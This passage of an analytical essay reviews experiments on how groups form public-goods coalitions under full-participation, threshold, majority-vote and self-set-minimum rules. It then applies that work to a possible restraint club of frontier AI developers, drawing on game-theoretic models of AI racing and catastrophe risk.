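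Players were significantly less likely to join when three members were enough. A rough calculation, which assumes that players decide independently, suggests how much less. All four join 57 percent of the time if each joins with a probability of 87 percent. At least three join 44 percent of the time if each joins with a probability of only 58 percent. A probability of 58 percent also implies three-member organizations in 33 percent of rounds and four-member ones in 11 percent, close to what happened. If players had still joined 87 percent of the time under the looser rule, they would have formed an organization in about 92 percent of rounds. That advantage disappeared completely, probably because people waited for others to join.

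The groups' histories fit this explanation. Under the at-least-three rule, four-member organizations formed 14 times, six of them in one group. None of the eight in the other groups lasted into the next round. Five were followed by a three-member organization and the other three by no organization.

The looser rule didn't do better as players gained experience either. The number of groups with an organization fell from 12 of 16 in the first round to 7 in the last. (Dannenberg and Gallier give 63 and 33 percent for these rounds, but those are the shares of players who were members, not the shares of groups.) Under the all-four rule, the number rose from 7 of 17 groups to 10. Neither trend is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

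Even free riders did no better under the looser rule. Players who did not join earned 27.1 points on average when three members were enough, compared with 28.2 for the average player when all four had to join. The difference is not significant, but a would-be free rider had no evident reason to prefer the looser rule, since the chance to exploit an organization is worth little if organizations seldom form.

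Under the third rule, players knew they would get a second attempt if the first failed. Groups reached full membership at the first attempt in about 33 percent of rounds, compared with 57 percent when there was no second chance. A player who held out could now hope that the other three would go ahead. The second attempt succeeded only about 29 percent of the time, less often than when groups started with the same threshold. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players learned from the failed first attempt that someone in the group intended to free ride, which made the rest less willing to join.

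The fallback saved enough rounds to offset most of the damage, so the totals under the two rules were similar. But a group will probably lose some of the benefit of announcing "everyone or nothing" if people know it will settle for less.

The all-four rule still failed in 43 percent of rounds. Some players may have seen no point in joining because they expected someone else to refuse. People also tended to repeat their own last decision, which would prolong an early failure. The hope of exploiting a smaller organization can't explain the failures, and neither can the hope of living off voluntary contributions. If the other three gave the average of 5.2 points, a player who gave nothing would earn about 26 points, well below the 32 available from joining.

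### Did players tolerate free riders?

Three-member organizations were common in Hamburg when the rules allowed them, and Gerber and colleagues read this as evidence against widespread inequality aversion. With no running cost, a player whose α is above 0.6 should refuse to be one of three members, and two such players in a group are normally enough to prevent a three-member organization.

Twelve of the 16 groups under the at-least-three rule formed more than one three-member organization. Gerber and colleagues therefore counted three people in each of these groups, or 56 percent of all players, as not very averse to inequality. They counted 19 percent as strongly averse to earning less than others, mostly because these players hardly ever joined. In the groups with a second chance, the figures were 50 and 25 percent. By contrast, they think only a strongly averse majority could explain the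 refusals in the 2009 experiment.

Differences in how much power each player had explain most of that contrast. In the 2009 game, one participant could veto an organization of three, whereas in Hamburg one averse player in a group of four could stay out while the other three went ahead. If 20 percent of people are strongly averse, about 82 percent of groups of four will include at most one of them. The same share of averse people can therefore produce frequent refusals in the 2009 game and frequent three-member organizations in Hamburg. The Hamburg estimates are also close to the share in Frankfurt, where about 20 percent of participants always voted against organizations that left out a few players.

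The word "tolerate" may also be too strong. Of the 49 three-member organizations that formed before the last round under the at-least-three rule, 33 were followed by a round with no organization, and only 15 by another organization of three. Players were significantly less likely to join after a three-member organization. Members may have resented the outsider, who gave only 2.5 points on average, or they may have wanted a turn as the outsider themselves. Either way, people seem to have accepted many of these organizations once and then abandoned them. Players also had to join before they knew whether there would be three members or four, and they had no vote afterwards, so someone who joined hoping for all four could not back out.

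The evidence from Hamburg shows that most people will sometimes join an organization that allows a free rider, but it is weaker evidence that they don't mind having one.

### Ten players who could cheat

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) tested a full-participation rule with ten players. Everyone joined in 88.5 percent of cases, even though such a rule should become harder to satisfy as groups grow.

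As in the lower-cost treatment of McEvoy's *Not It*, a contribution cost the contributor 7 experimental dollars and paid each player 3. But here each member also paid about 8 for an enforcer, who audited members with a probability of 80 percent and imposed a fine of 6 on those who had not contributed. A member who cheated saved the 7 but lost the 3 their own contribution would have returned, for a gain of 4. The expected fine was 4.8, so members who cared only about average earnings should have complied.

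The experimenters set the threshold at either six or ten. Six was the smallest number at which members profited if they all complied. As in *Not It*, players could watch others join or decline, and groups changed after each of the 13 rounds. The first- and last-round figures below come from Dannenberg and Gallier's survey, which covers the published version of the study.

| | Six of ten must join | All ten must join |
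|---|---|---|
| Organizations formed | 53.8% | 88.5% |
| Players who joined, first and last round | 73%, 65% | 98%, 93% |
| Members who complied, first and last round | 83%, 62% | 87%, 63% |
| Members who complied, all rounds | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Average number of contributions | 2.46 | 6.31 |
| Average earnings of a complying member | 7.67 | 15.46 |

Requiring full participation more than doubled contributions, but the comparison overstates how much more willing people are to join when the organization can't form without them. Besides preventing players from free riding by staying out, the requirement made joining much more profitable. If everyone complies, a member of a six-player organization earns about 11 dollars, only 3 more than without it, while a member of a ten-player organization earns 23, or 15 more.

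Cheating made the smaller organization even less attractive. Complying members averaged 7.67, slightly less than the 8 they would have had without it, though the difference is not statistically significant. A player who declined to be the sixth member may have reasonably expected others to cheat. But cheating can't explain most of the failures. With the same costs and threshold but automatic compliance, organizations formed in 61.5 percent of cases, not significantly more often than the 53.8 percent when members could cheat.

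Contributions averaged 2.46 when members had to pay for enforcement, compared with 4.10 in a treatment with a threshold of three members and free, automatic compliance. In theory, making members pay should have increased contributions, because it raises the smallest profitable organization from three members to six. Members need more contributions to cover the extra cost. But requiring more members did not guarantee more contributions when the organization was barely worth joining and some members cheated.

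Requiring everyone to join did not make members comply either. About three in ten still cheated, and the rate did not differ significantly between the two thresholds. When all ten had to join, groups averaged 3.69 contributions below the maximum, 1.15 because no organization formed and 2.54 because members cheated. Cheating cost a member 0.8 experimental dollars (8 US cents) on average. A cheater usually lost 2 dollars but had a one-in-five chance of gaining 4. The experiment did not test a larger fine, which might well have stopped the cheating.

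### Letting players choose the threshold

The experimenter imposed the threshold in both studies. Sovereign countries or competing firms would have to adopt one themselves, and those who hope to free ride might not agree to a rule that stops them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model countries that first set the minimum by unanimous vote and then decide whether to join. In equilibrium, the minimum is binding and sustains a treaty that some, but not all, countries sign. Under certain conditions on payoffs, countries can also choose to require full participation.

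One way to see why a free rider might agree is to consider players who vote before they know whether they will be members or outsiders. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, use this approach. Six players start with 10 points each, and anyone who contributes gives up all 10. Each contribution pays every player 4.5. If s players join and each player has the same chance of being among them, expected earnings are

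10 + 4.5s − 10 · s/6.

With an organization of three, a player is equally likely to earn 13.5 points as a member or 23.5 as an outsider, which averages 18.5. With an organization of six, the average is 27. Even someone who cares only about money should therefore vote to require everyone to join.

The argument assumes that players can vote on a threshold and that the result will be binding. Gerber and colleagues note that one could also ask why players use a particular voting rule, add another stage to explain it, and so on indefinitely.

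In the experiment by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, groups usually chose to require full participation. Dannenberg and Gallier report that, in the results published in 2015, groups of six whose members changed between rounds adopted a threshold of six 77 percent of the time. When they did, the organization formed 91 percent of the time, so about 70 percent of cases ended in full participation. The 2011 version, which used different data and fixed groups, had similar results. Groups adopted the threshold 72 percent of the time, and all six players joined in 95 percent of those cases.

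Another treatment in the 2011 version distinguishes wanting a large group total from wanting no free riders. Contributions after the third added nothing to anyone's earnings. An organization of three gives its members 13.5 points each and the outsiders 23.5 each, for a group total of 111. An organization of six also gives its members 13.5 each, but the total is only 81, because three of them each contribute 10 points that benefit no one. With no organization, the total is 60. Players who care only about money should vote for a threshold of three.

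They did so less than half the time, casting 43 percent of their votes for three and 27 percent for six. Groups adopted a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the organization never formed in 31 of them. In 29 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked it had voted for a threshold of three or more, and 18 of these people had voted for exactly three. They then refused to be the third member, although joining would have raised their earnings.

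McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund explain this by inequality aversion. Someone with an α above about 0.58 would rather have no organization than be one of three members, but would most like three others to join. Such a person has reason to vote for three and then decline to join. In fixed groups, a player might also refuse now so that someone else will join next time. That motive is weaker when groups change between rounds, yet players in the published experiment also often blocked profitable organizations that allowed free riding.

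This treatment tests full participation more cleanly than the ten-player experiment, because in groups with equal returns a member earns 13.5 with or without full participation. In those groups, the organization formed all 12 times that players adopted a threshold of six, which suggests that people readily pay their share when nobody can avoid paying. It formed only 15 of the 33 times that they adopted a threshold of three. But in groups where some players had higher returns than others, the organization formed about equally often under the two thresholds, 10 out of 19 times and 13 out of 26. There were only three groups of each kind, and they chose their own thresholds, so the difference may reflect who happened to be in them.

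### Why did ten players succeed where eight and twelve failed?

In the experiment by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, all ten players usually joined, while the groups of eight and twelve that Detemple and Kosfeld studied hardly ever founded an organization. One obvious difference is how much a player could earn by refusing to join. The table shows a player's earnings when everyone else is ready to join, assuming that members comply and players who aren't bound contribute nothing.

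| Experiment | Player joins and the organization forms | Player stays out and the others go ahead | Player stays out and there is no organization | How often the others go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, all four required | 32 | – | 20 | Never |
| Hamburg, three required | 32 | 44 | 20 | Always |
| Ten players, all required | 23 | – | 8 | Never |
| Ten players, six required | 23 | 35 | 8 | Always |
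| Frankfurt, groups of eight | 23 | 31 | 10 | 12% |
| Frankfurt, groups of twelve | 23 | 32 | 10 | 28% |

In Frankfurt, a player who refused to join could hope to earn 31 or 32 points, which is impossible under a strict rule. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because holding out for that payoff was a poor bet in groups of eight. Players in those groups earned about 13 points when a vote failed, since people still gave a little. Based on how often votes passed, a player whose seven partners had all offered to join would have earned about 15 points on average by staying out and 22 by offering to join. In groups of twelve, the averages were roughly the same, about 18 points for staying out and 19 for offering to join, though the second figure is based on only five votes.

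A bigger problem for these groups was that the other players were seldom all ready to join. Players in Frankfurt made their offers simultaneously, so those who expected several others to stay out had little reason to join. The ten players, by contrast, could watch others join before deciding. The last to decide might see nine people waiting and know that joining would earn each of them 15 dollars more.

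The Hamburg results suggest that this visibility matters, because players there also faced a strict rule but decided simultaneously. The earlier calculation implies that they joined 87 percent of the time. If people in larger groups did the same, all players would join in 33 percent of groups of eight, 25 percent of groups of ten and 19 percent of groups of twelve. Those rates would be higher than in Frankfurt, where groups of eight founded an organization that included everyone in 10 percent of rounds and groups of twelve did so in about 1 percent. But they would be far below the 88.5 percent that the ten-player groups achieved, which would require each player to join almost 99 percent of the time.

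Other differences favored the ten players. Full participation nearly tripled their earnings, compared with increases of 60 percent in Hamburg and 130 percent in Frankfurt. They could join and still cheat, so joining committed them to less. They also met a new group each round, so they had fewer opportunities to hold out for a better deal later.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping Detemple and Kosfeld's payoffs and automatic contributions and changing only the procedure. Some groups of four, eight and twelve would use the original offer and vote. Others would require everyone to join from the start, with members deciding simultaneously in some groups and seeing one another's decisions as they were made in the rest. If most large groups under this requirement succeeded with simultaneous decisions, the later vote and the hope of free riding would explain the failures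 in Frankfurt. If only the groups that could see one another's decisions succeeded, the main obstacle would be uncertainty about whether everyone else will join. If large groups failed under all three procedures, the high success rate with ten players probably came from the larger gains or the chance to cheat.

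## Do majority votes or lighter obligations work better?

A unanimity rule is attractive because nobody has to accept a decision they oppose. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that it guarantees an efficient result. However, Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, found that majority rule can leave groups in a public goods game better off. But when membership is voluntary, people who expect to lose the vote can stay out. A lighter obligation might attract them, though each member then gives less. Researchers have tested both majority votes and lighter obligations, mostly with groups of ten, and usually found that improvements in one respect came with losses in another.

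### Majority votes among ten players

Researchers in Tokyo had 270 people play versions of the 2009 game in groups of ten. They kept the endowment of 20 points, the running cost of 2 and the return of 0.4, so an organization still needed three members to be profitable. The participants had to agree unanimously in some groups, while a majority was enough in others, with a random draw to break ties. Some versions added a third option, an organization whose members gave half their endowment. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most votes won.

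The version with a unanimous vote and no half option repeats the 2009 game with ten players instead of four. Detemple and Kosfeld had lowered each player's return as groups grew, but here it stayed the same, so larger groups had far more to gain. Each player would earn 79.80 points in an organization of ten, compared with 31.50 in one of four. Yet the largest organization under any voting rule had only eight members. The three groups that played this version without earlier practice founded an organization in 30 percent of rounds, compared with 43 percent for the groups of four in 2009. They contributed 25 percent of their endowment, compared with 23 percent for groups that could not found an organization.

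The organizations that passed a unanimous vote most often had five members, so five people bound themselves while five others stayed free. These votes seem to contrast with the refusals of 2009, but refusing also meant giving up much more. If outsiders give nothing, each of five members earns 39.60 points, almost double the 20 they would earn without an organization. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a participant refuses only if their α is above 1.7, whereas an α above 0.48 was enough to refuse an organization of three in a group of four.

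The next table combines groups with and without earlier practice. The average number of members per round includes rounds without an organization, which count as zero.

| Voting rule | Options | Proposals founded | Average size when founded | Members in an average round | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Nothing or everything | 49% | 5.2 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Majority | Nothing or everything | 62% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 33% |
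| Unanimity | Nothing, half or everything | 10% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Plurality | Nothing, half or everything | 62% | 4.2 | 2.5 | 37% |

At least one player offered to join in 97 percent of rounds under majority and plurality rule and in all rounds under unanimity, so groups reached a vote almost as often without unanimity, but fewer players took part. The researchers estimated that dropping unanimity cut a player's odds of joining by between a third and two thirds. For a proposal of a given size, it raised the odds of founding the organization about 17-fold.

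With only two options, majority votes produced organizations more often than unanimous votes did, but the organizations were smaller. These differences nearly canceled out, so in an average round between two and three of the ten players gave everything under either rule. The researchers found no significant effect of the voting rule on contributions or efficiency.

The similar averages are weak evidence that the rules are equally good, because new and experienced players showed opposite results. Groups of new players contributed 35 percent under majority rule and 25 percent under unanimity, while experienced groups contributed 29 percent under majority rule and 37 percent under unanimity. These figures come from only two to four groups each, and the experienced groups had not all had the same practice. Those under unanimity had just played 20 rounds with the half option, in which they founded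 almost nothing. The researchers suspect that this served as a warning.

### Why fewer people join when they can lose the vote

Under unanimity, a participant can back out by voting no, but under majority rule the others can bind them anyway, as happened to people in Tokyo. Members of a two-person organization that demands everything earn 15 points each, 5 fewer than they would without an organization, yet groups using majority or plurality rule founded about half of the two-person organizations that came to a vote. With the half option available, there were 55 such proposals, and only 11 ended with both participants in an organization that neither had voted to dissolve. Most of the other pairs that ended up in an organization did so because the random draw went against the person who had voted no.

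Majority rule also makes free riding safer, since a single objector can no longer stop the others from going ahead. Groups using majority or plurality rule founded more than 70 percent of organizations with four participants and every one with five or more. If four others have offered to join, a fifth player earns 39.60 points by joining. A fifth player who stays out earns 52 if the others go ahead and about 20 if they don't, which averages 42.40 at a founding rate of 70 percent. Staying out therefore earns more on average, and its advantage grows as the founding rate rises.

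Majority rule doesn't have this drawback when nobody can stay out. In another version, the Tokyo researchers placed all ten players in the organization and let them decide only how to vote. Plurality rule then produced full contributions every time, although about 20 percent of the votes were for dissolving the organization. Some people persistently voted to dissolve it, and under unanimity they would have defeated the organization in every round. They can't have been objecting to free riders, because there were none. The naysayers in Frankfurt, by contrast, almost always approved organizations that included everyone.

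Groups can also introduce punishment without a collective decision. In *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games*, Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues (2016) let each of four players decide alone whether to acquire the right to punish. Those who did could pay one point to take three from anyone in the group. When the right was free, about 60 percent of players acquired it, and contributions rose as much as in groups where everyone had it automatically. Charging one point for the right, out of an endowment of 20, eliminated the gain. Fewer players acquired it, and those who did punished high contributors about as much as low ones.

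Like Oliver's strikers, the players who acquired the right did not need their targets' consent and did not commit to contributing themselves. A few volunteers can evidently enforce contributions from a group, but the experiment does not show whether people would submit to rules that do not bind outsiders.

### Asking members for less

In the Tokyo experiment, the half option did the most harm when the vote had to be unanimous. Participants had to agree on one of three options without communicating, and they founded only 10 percent of the organizations they proposed. Under plurality rule, the option did little harm and may have helped slightly. Its supporters under that rule were mainly inexperienced players in small organizations, for whom it may have been a compromise between contributing everything and giving up on the organization.

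Participants could still vote for full contributions, so this does not show whether a lighter obligation attracts members when everyone knows about it in advance. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested that in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, with 500 students in Magdeburg in 2009. They assigned ten groups of ten to each of five sets of rules. Groups stayed together for ten paid rounds and did not vote on whether to found the organization.

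Each additional point a player gave cost more than the one before. If player i gives q_i, that player earns

10 · (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_10) − q_i².

A player who cares only about their own earnings gives 5 points, whatever the others do. The group as a whole does best if everyone gives 50 points. An organization with k members maximizes its members' combined earnings if each gives 5k points, so the obligation grows with membership.

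Under that full obligation, only an organization of three is stable in the cartel theorists' sense. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus had suggested in 2008 that an organization could grow by asking for less. If members have to give only a fraction r of the full obligation, nobody gains by leaving as long as

k ≤ (2 + √(3 − 2r)) / r.

The limit is three members under the full obligation (r = 1) and six under the half obligation (r = 0.5). Each member would give 15 points in either case, so the total contribution would double from 45 points with three members to 90 with six.

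The extra members did not come.

| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution of all ten players |
|---|---|---|
| No organization possible | – | 12.3 |
| Full obligation | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Half obligation | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members set their own minimum | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| All ten players must take part in setting a minimum | 10 | 22.1 |

Halving the obligation did not attract more members. This may be partly because it also reduced what members could achieve together. With three members, each had to give 7.5 points, not much more than the 5 they would have given for selfish reasons. A fourth player would have gained 50 points by joining, but only one round in ten counted and 100 points were worth one euro, so the expected gain was about 5 cents. Players could easily have overlooked it or thought it too small to give up their freedom for. With no more members and a lighter obligation,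 groups gave significantly less than groups with no organization at all.

The full obligation was also disappointing. Over all rounds, it did no better than voluntary contributions, although it had a small advantage in the last five rounds, when voluntary contributions had fallen.

### Letting members set the minimum

More people joined when members could decide how much to demand. Each member proposed a minimum contribution after learning how many had joined, and the lowest proposal applied to all members, who were free to give more. Dannenberg and Gallier report that in the version of the study published as *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), 64 percent of players were willing to join at first, compared with 40 percent under the full obligation. By the final round, the figures had fallen to 48 and 29 percent.

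People seem to have joined because they could control how much they had to give, rather than because they expected to give less. Organizations whose members set their own minimum attracted more people than those with the half obligation, even though their members gave 83 percent of their joint optimum on average, compared with the 50 percent that the half obligation required. A member could respond to a low turnout by proposing a low minimum, and nobody had to give more than they had proposed.

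This control made organizations larger but less demanding. Members of larger organizations fell further short of their joint optimum. By the formula above, an organization of five is stable only if it demands no more than about 66 percent of that optimum. Dannenberg and colleagues found that the minimums members agreed on closely followed the formula's limits. Players were also less likely to join after a round when the minimum was high relative to the optimum.

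One low proposal is enough to keep everyone's required contribution low, and a large organization is more likely to contain someone who makes one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average proposal also fell relative to the optimum as membership grew. Members may have been unwilling to let outsiders gain too much, or they may not have raised their proposals as fast as the optimum rose.

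Contributions were highest when all ten players had to take part and the lowest proposed minimum applied to everyone, but even then they averaged less than half of the optimal amount. The minimum rose over the rounds until it approached the optimum in 60 percent of these groups, and stayed low in the other 40 percent. Compulsory participation removed the free riders, but a single reluctant player could still keep the minimum low by proposing a low one.

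Members could also choose the minimum by majority vote, so that the lowest proposer no longer sets it. Dannenberg (2010), in *Voting in International Environmental Agreements*, compared unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority. Organizations that required unanimity were relatively large and demanded moderate contributions, while those that used majority votes demanded very high contributions and attracted few members. Total welfare did not differ significantly. As in Tokyo, people were less willing to take part when they could no longer block a decision, though here they voted on how much to give.

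### A common commitment among unequal players

A similar rule did much better in Munich. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had groups of four negotiate over contributions to a public good. The players differed in their endowments and in how much they gained from the public good. Participation was voluntary, and anyone who stayed out could contribute any amount. Those who joined had three minutes to make and revise proposals that all participants could see.

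The experiment compared three kinds of commitment. With individual commitments, each participant decided only their own contribution. With a complex common commitment, participants had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person. With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed a minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied. The table shows contributions as a percentage of the amount that would be best for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

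| Commitment | Players who took part | Contributions, enforced | Contributions, not enforced | Contributions, enforced, identical players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Complex common | 88% | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| Uniform common | 82% | 83% | 52% | 57% |

The first column shows participation rates for the enforced agreements among unequal players. About as many people joined the uniform commitment as the individual one, although staying out of the uniform one was more tempting because its members gave more. When all four took part, they committed to 96 percent of the best amount.

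The incentives explain much of this success. With individual commitments, a player who promises more raises only their own contribution. Under the uniform rule, the player with the lowest proposal can raise everybody's contribution by proposing more, which usually increases their own earnings when there are at least three participants. A high proposal is also safe because it takes effect only if all the other participants have proposed at least as much.

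The complex commitment failed mainly because participants couldn't agree. Only 43 percent of those negotiations ended in an agreement, but participants who agreed reached 87 percent of the best amount. Each player preferred a deal in which the others gave more, and no division of the burden stood out as obvious.

To check this explanation, Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated the enforced negotiations with four identical players, for whom equal contributions are an obvious solution. The uniform rule lost its advantage. They conclude that it had succeeded among unequal players mainly because it spared them the search for a deal. But the complex commitment improved only from 48 to 58 percent, while the uniform one fell from 83 to 57 percent. Easier bargaining can explain the improvement but not the fall. Participation was somewhat lower among identical players, which may partly explain the fall.

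Enforcement raised contributions by 31 points under the uniform rule, compared with 11 and 14 points under the other two commitments. Even without enforcement, players under the uniform rule contributed more than players under either of the other commitments did with it.

Participation was 82 percent in Munich but fell to 48 percent in Magdeburg, although the rule for setting the minimum was much the same. The Munich groups had four players instead of ten, met new partners after every round and could see one another's proposals before settling on their own. Any of these differences could have raised participation, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

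Schmidt and Ockenfels favor a uniform minimum price on carbon, but they worry that climate negotiations involve much larger groups than the experiments. Among 192 countries, some will always want a price close to zero, so there would be no cooperation if the lowest proposal applied to all of them. They therefore suggest that a few large emitters, such as the United States, China, Europe and Japan, agree on a price first. These emitters could then use border taxes and financial support to persuade other countries to join.

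## How far does the laboratory game resemble a club of AI developers that agree to hold back?

Schmidt and Ockenfels wanted climate talks to begin with a few large emitters. Frontier AI already has few parties, since a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, develop the most capable models. In a restraint club, some of these companies or their governments would agree to binding limits on frontier development, and outsiders would not be bound. The laboratory game captures one difficulty with such a club, which is that outsiders are safer too if the members make a catastrophe less likely. But an outsider in the laboratory can't harm the members, whereas an AI developer that stays outside may overtake them. That gives members a reason to refuse a partial club even if they don't care about fairness.

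### How the parts match up

| The 2009 game | A restraint club |
|---|---|
| Four players with equal endowments | A few leading companies, or chiefly the United States and China |
| Each member puts 20 points into the project | Each member slows its research, limits its models or pauses |
| The project pays every player the same return | Everyone faces a lower risk of catastrophe |
| The software collects members' contributions | Inspectors check data centers and report violations |
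| An outsider keeps 20 points and shares the return | An outsider is safer too, and also gains ground on the members |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two advantages of staying outside such a club. Countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities, but they prefer to keep their own edge in development.

If the United States and China are the only players, a partial organization has a single member, who would lose money in the 2009 game by going ahead alone. The puzzling refusals to form partial organizations that would have been profitable for their members can occur only with at least three players, so they are more relevant to a club of companies, or to a US–Chinese agreement that third countries might undercut, than to whether the two countries would agree with each other.

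Holding back may also be harder for an AI developer than contributing 20 points is for a laboratory participant. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Many of these commitments run for years and pay off only if development stays fast. A company with such commitments gives up more by slowing down, which makes founding a club less likely.

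### What if the outsider gets ahead?

As an illustration, we can add rivalry to the 2009 payoffs to see how it changes the vote, though nobody has measured the loss involved. Suppose that each member loses L points when one of the four players stays outside and gets ahead. If all four join, or if no organization forms, nobody gets ahead, so nobody loses points. Each member of an organization of three then earns 23.33 − L points at a return of 0.4 and 38.33 − L at a return of 0.65, compared with 20 without an organization. Members are therefore worse off with the organization once L exceeds 3.33 at the lower return or 18.33 at the higher one.

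The next table also shows how strongly a participant must dislike being behind (α in the Fehr–Schmidt model) to refuse. The calculation assumes the outsider's earnings do not change, so the gap between outsider and member grows by L.

| Loss L | Member earns, a = 0.4 | Refuses if α is above | Member earns, a = 0.65 | Refuses if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.33 | 0.48 | 38.33 | 2.66 |
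| 2 | 21.33 | 0.18 | 36.33 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 18.33 | Everyone refuses | 33.33 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 13.33 | Everyone refuses | 28.33 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 3.33 | Everyone refuses | 18.33 | Everyone refuses |

A small loss makes refusals more likely because members gain less and fall further behind non-members. If the loss is large enough, everyone refuses, even people who don't care about fairness.

A large competitive loss discourages partial clubs but helps hold a complete one together, as long as everybody can see who has really joined. Members of an organization of all four players still earn 31.50 or 51.50 points each, but once L is above the limit, no smaller organization is profitable (assuming that two outsiders do at least as much damage as one). If one player leaves, the other three will therefore refuse to go on alone, and the player who left will get 20 points instead of 44 or 59. In the original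 game, the threat to refuse was credible only if some players disliked inequality or expected to gain in later rounds. Here it is credible even among selfish players in a single round.

The distinction between envy and rivalry matters when choosing a remedy. With the lower return and a loss of 5 points, members earn 18.33, less than they would with no organization. A fine that destroys 15 of the outsider's points would reduce envy but leave members' earnings unchanged. Reducing the loss to 1 point would raise their earnings to 22.33 and make the organization profitable, although a participant with an α above 0.32 would still refuse it.

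Resentment may fade if an outsider contributes something or has an accepted reason for being exempt, such as having hardly any AI industry. To reduce the outsider's lead, members would have to restrict its access to chips, protect their research from theft or be ready to restart quickly. A payment from the outsider to the members would address both the resentment and the lead, but only as far as money can make up for the loss, which it probably can't if members fear for their security.

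One way to tell rivalry from resentment is to look at which outsiders members object to. Members motivated by rivalry have little reason to worry about a country that is years behind, but resentful members could object to it as strongly as to a close competitor.

### How large is the outsider's advantage?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both of the outsider's advantages together. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the model's starting scenario, labs racing at full speed have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

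Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time, for a lab to accept it. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers this hazard by about 0.083, whereas a common rule that maximizes the three labs' joint payoff requires a reduction of only 0.0025. Free riding, in the sense of ignoring the danger to the other labs, accounts for 0.005 of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 0.075.

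That split is not an estimate of how real labs behave. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The effects on risk are more informative:

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing: three labs race | 75% |
| Each lab takes full account of the danger it creates, but still competes | 33% |
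| Speed no longer helps win the prize, but labs still ignore the danger to others | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 6% |

The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which problem we remove first. The average over both orders is 65 percent when the starting risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent. So the competitive lead is important in both scenarios, but it isn't clearly more important than the free benefit.

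Gan's model also differs from the linear laboratory game, in which every member adds the same amount to the project. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 percent. If the other two also follow the rule, the risk falls by another 51 points, to 6 percent. If Gan is right, a club of only some AI labs reduces risk by less than their share of the labs would suggest, which gives players another reason to insist that everyone join. *Who Can Say No?* goes further and argues that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

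Two-country models differ on whether either country would want to be the outsider. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The outsider does best, as in the laboratory, but the country that holds back alone does worse than if both raced, as in the illustration when L is large. The values Gan assigns to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

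By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to artificial general intelligence is dangerous even for the winner. In their payoff table, two countries each get 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, neither country would want to leave an agreement that the other was keeping, though each might still race if it feared that the other would.

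*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how one model can lead to such different conclusions. Two states choose between pausing, which is assumed to be safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. If the perceived harm is low, both race, especially when they are nearly equal. If it is high enough, both pause. In between, both may prefer a mutual pause but fear being the only one to stop. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

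AI developers might hold back without an organization. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and respond immediately. Disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. At low risk, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep capabilities in step with safety research. At high risk, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium.

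When the risk beyond the safe level is constant, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if that risk is at least

(1 − g) · (α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety research relative to a firm's top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as the rival's capability grows. This α is unrelated to inequality aversion. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Stronger rivalry raises β and lowers the threshold, because more of the firms' gains from racing cancel out. This agrees with the illustration above, where rivalry hurts partial clubs but makes restraint by everyone easier to sustain.

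Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to a rival's speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. However, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was statistically weaker, and both findings come from unplanned analyses. Because the setback affected only the player who took the risk, the experiment tested competitive pressure but not free riding on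 other people's safety.

### What if members can cheat?

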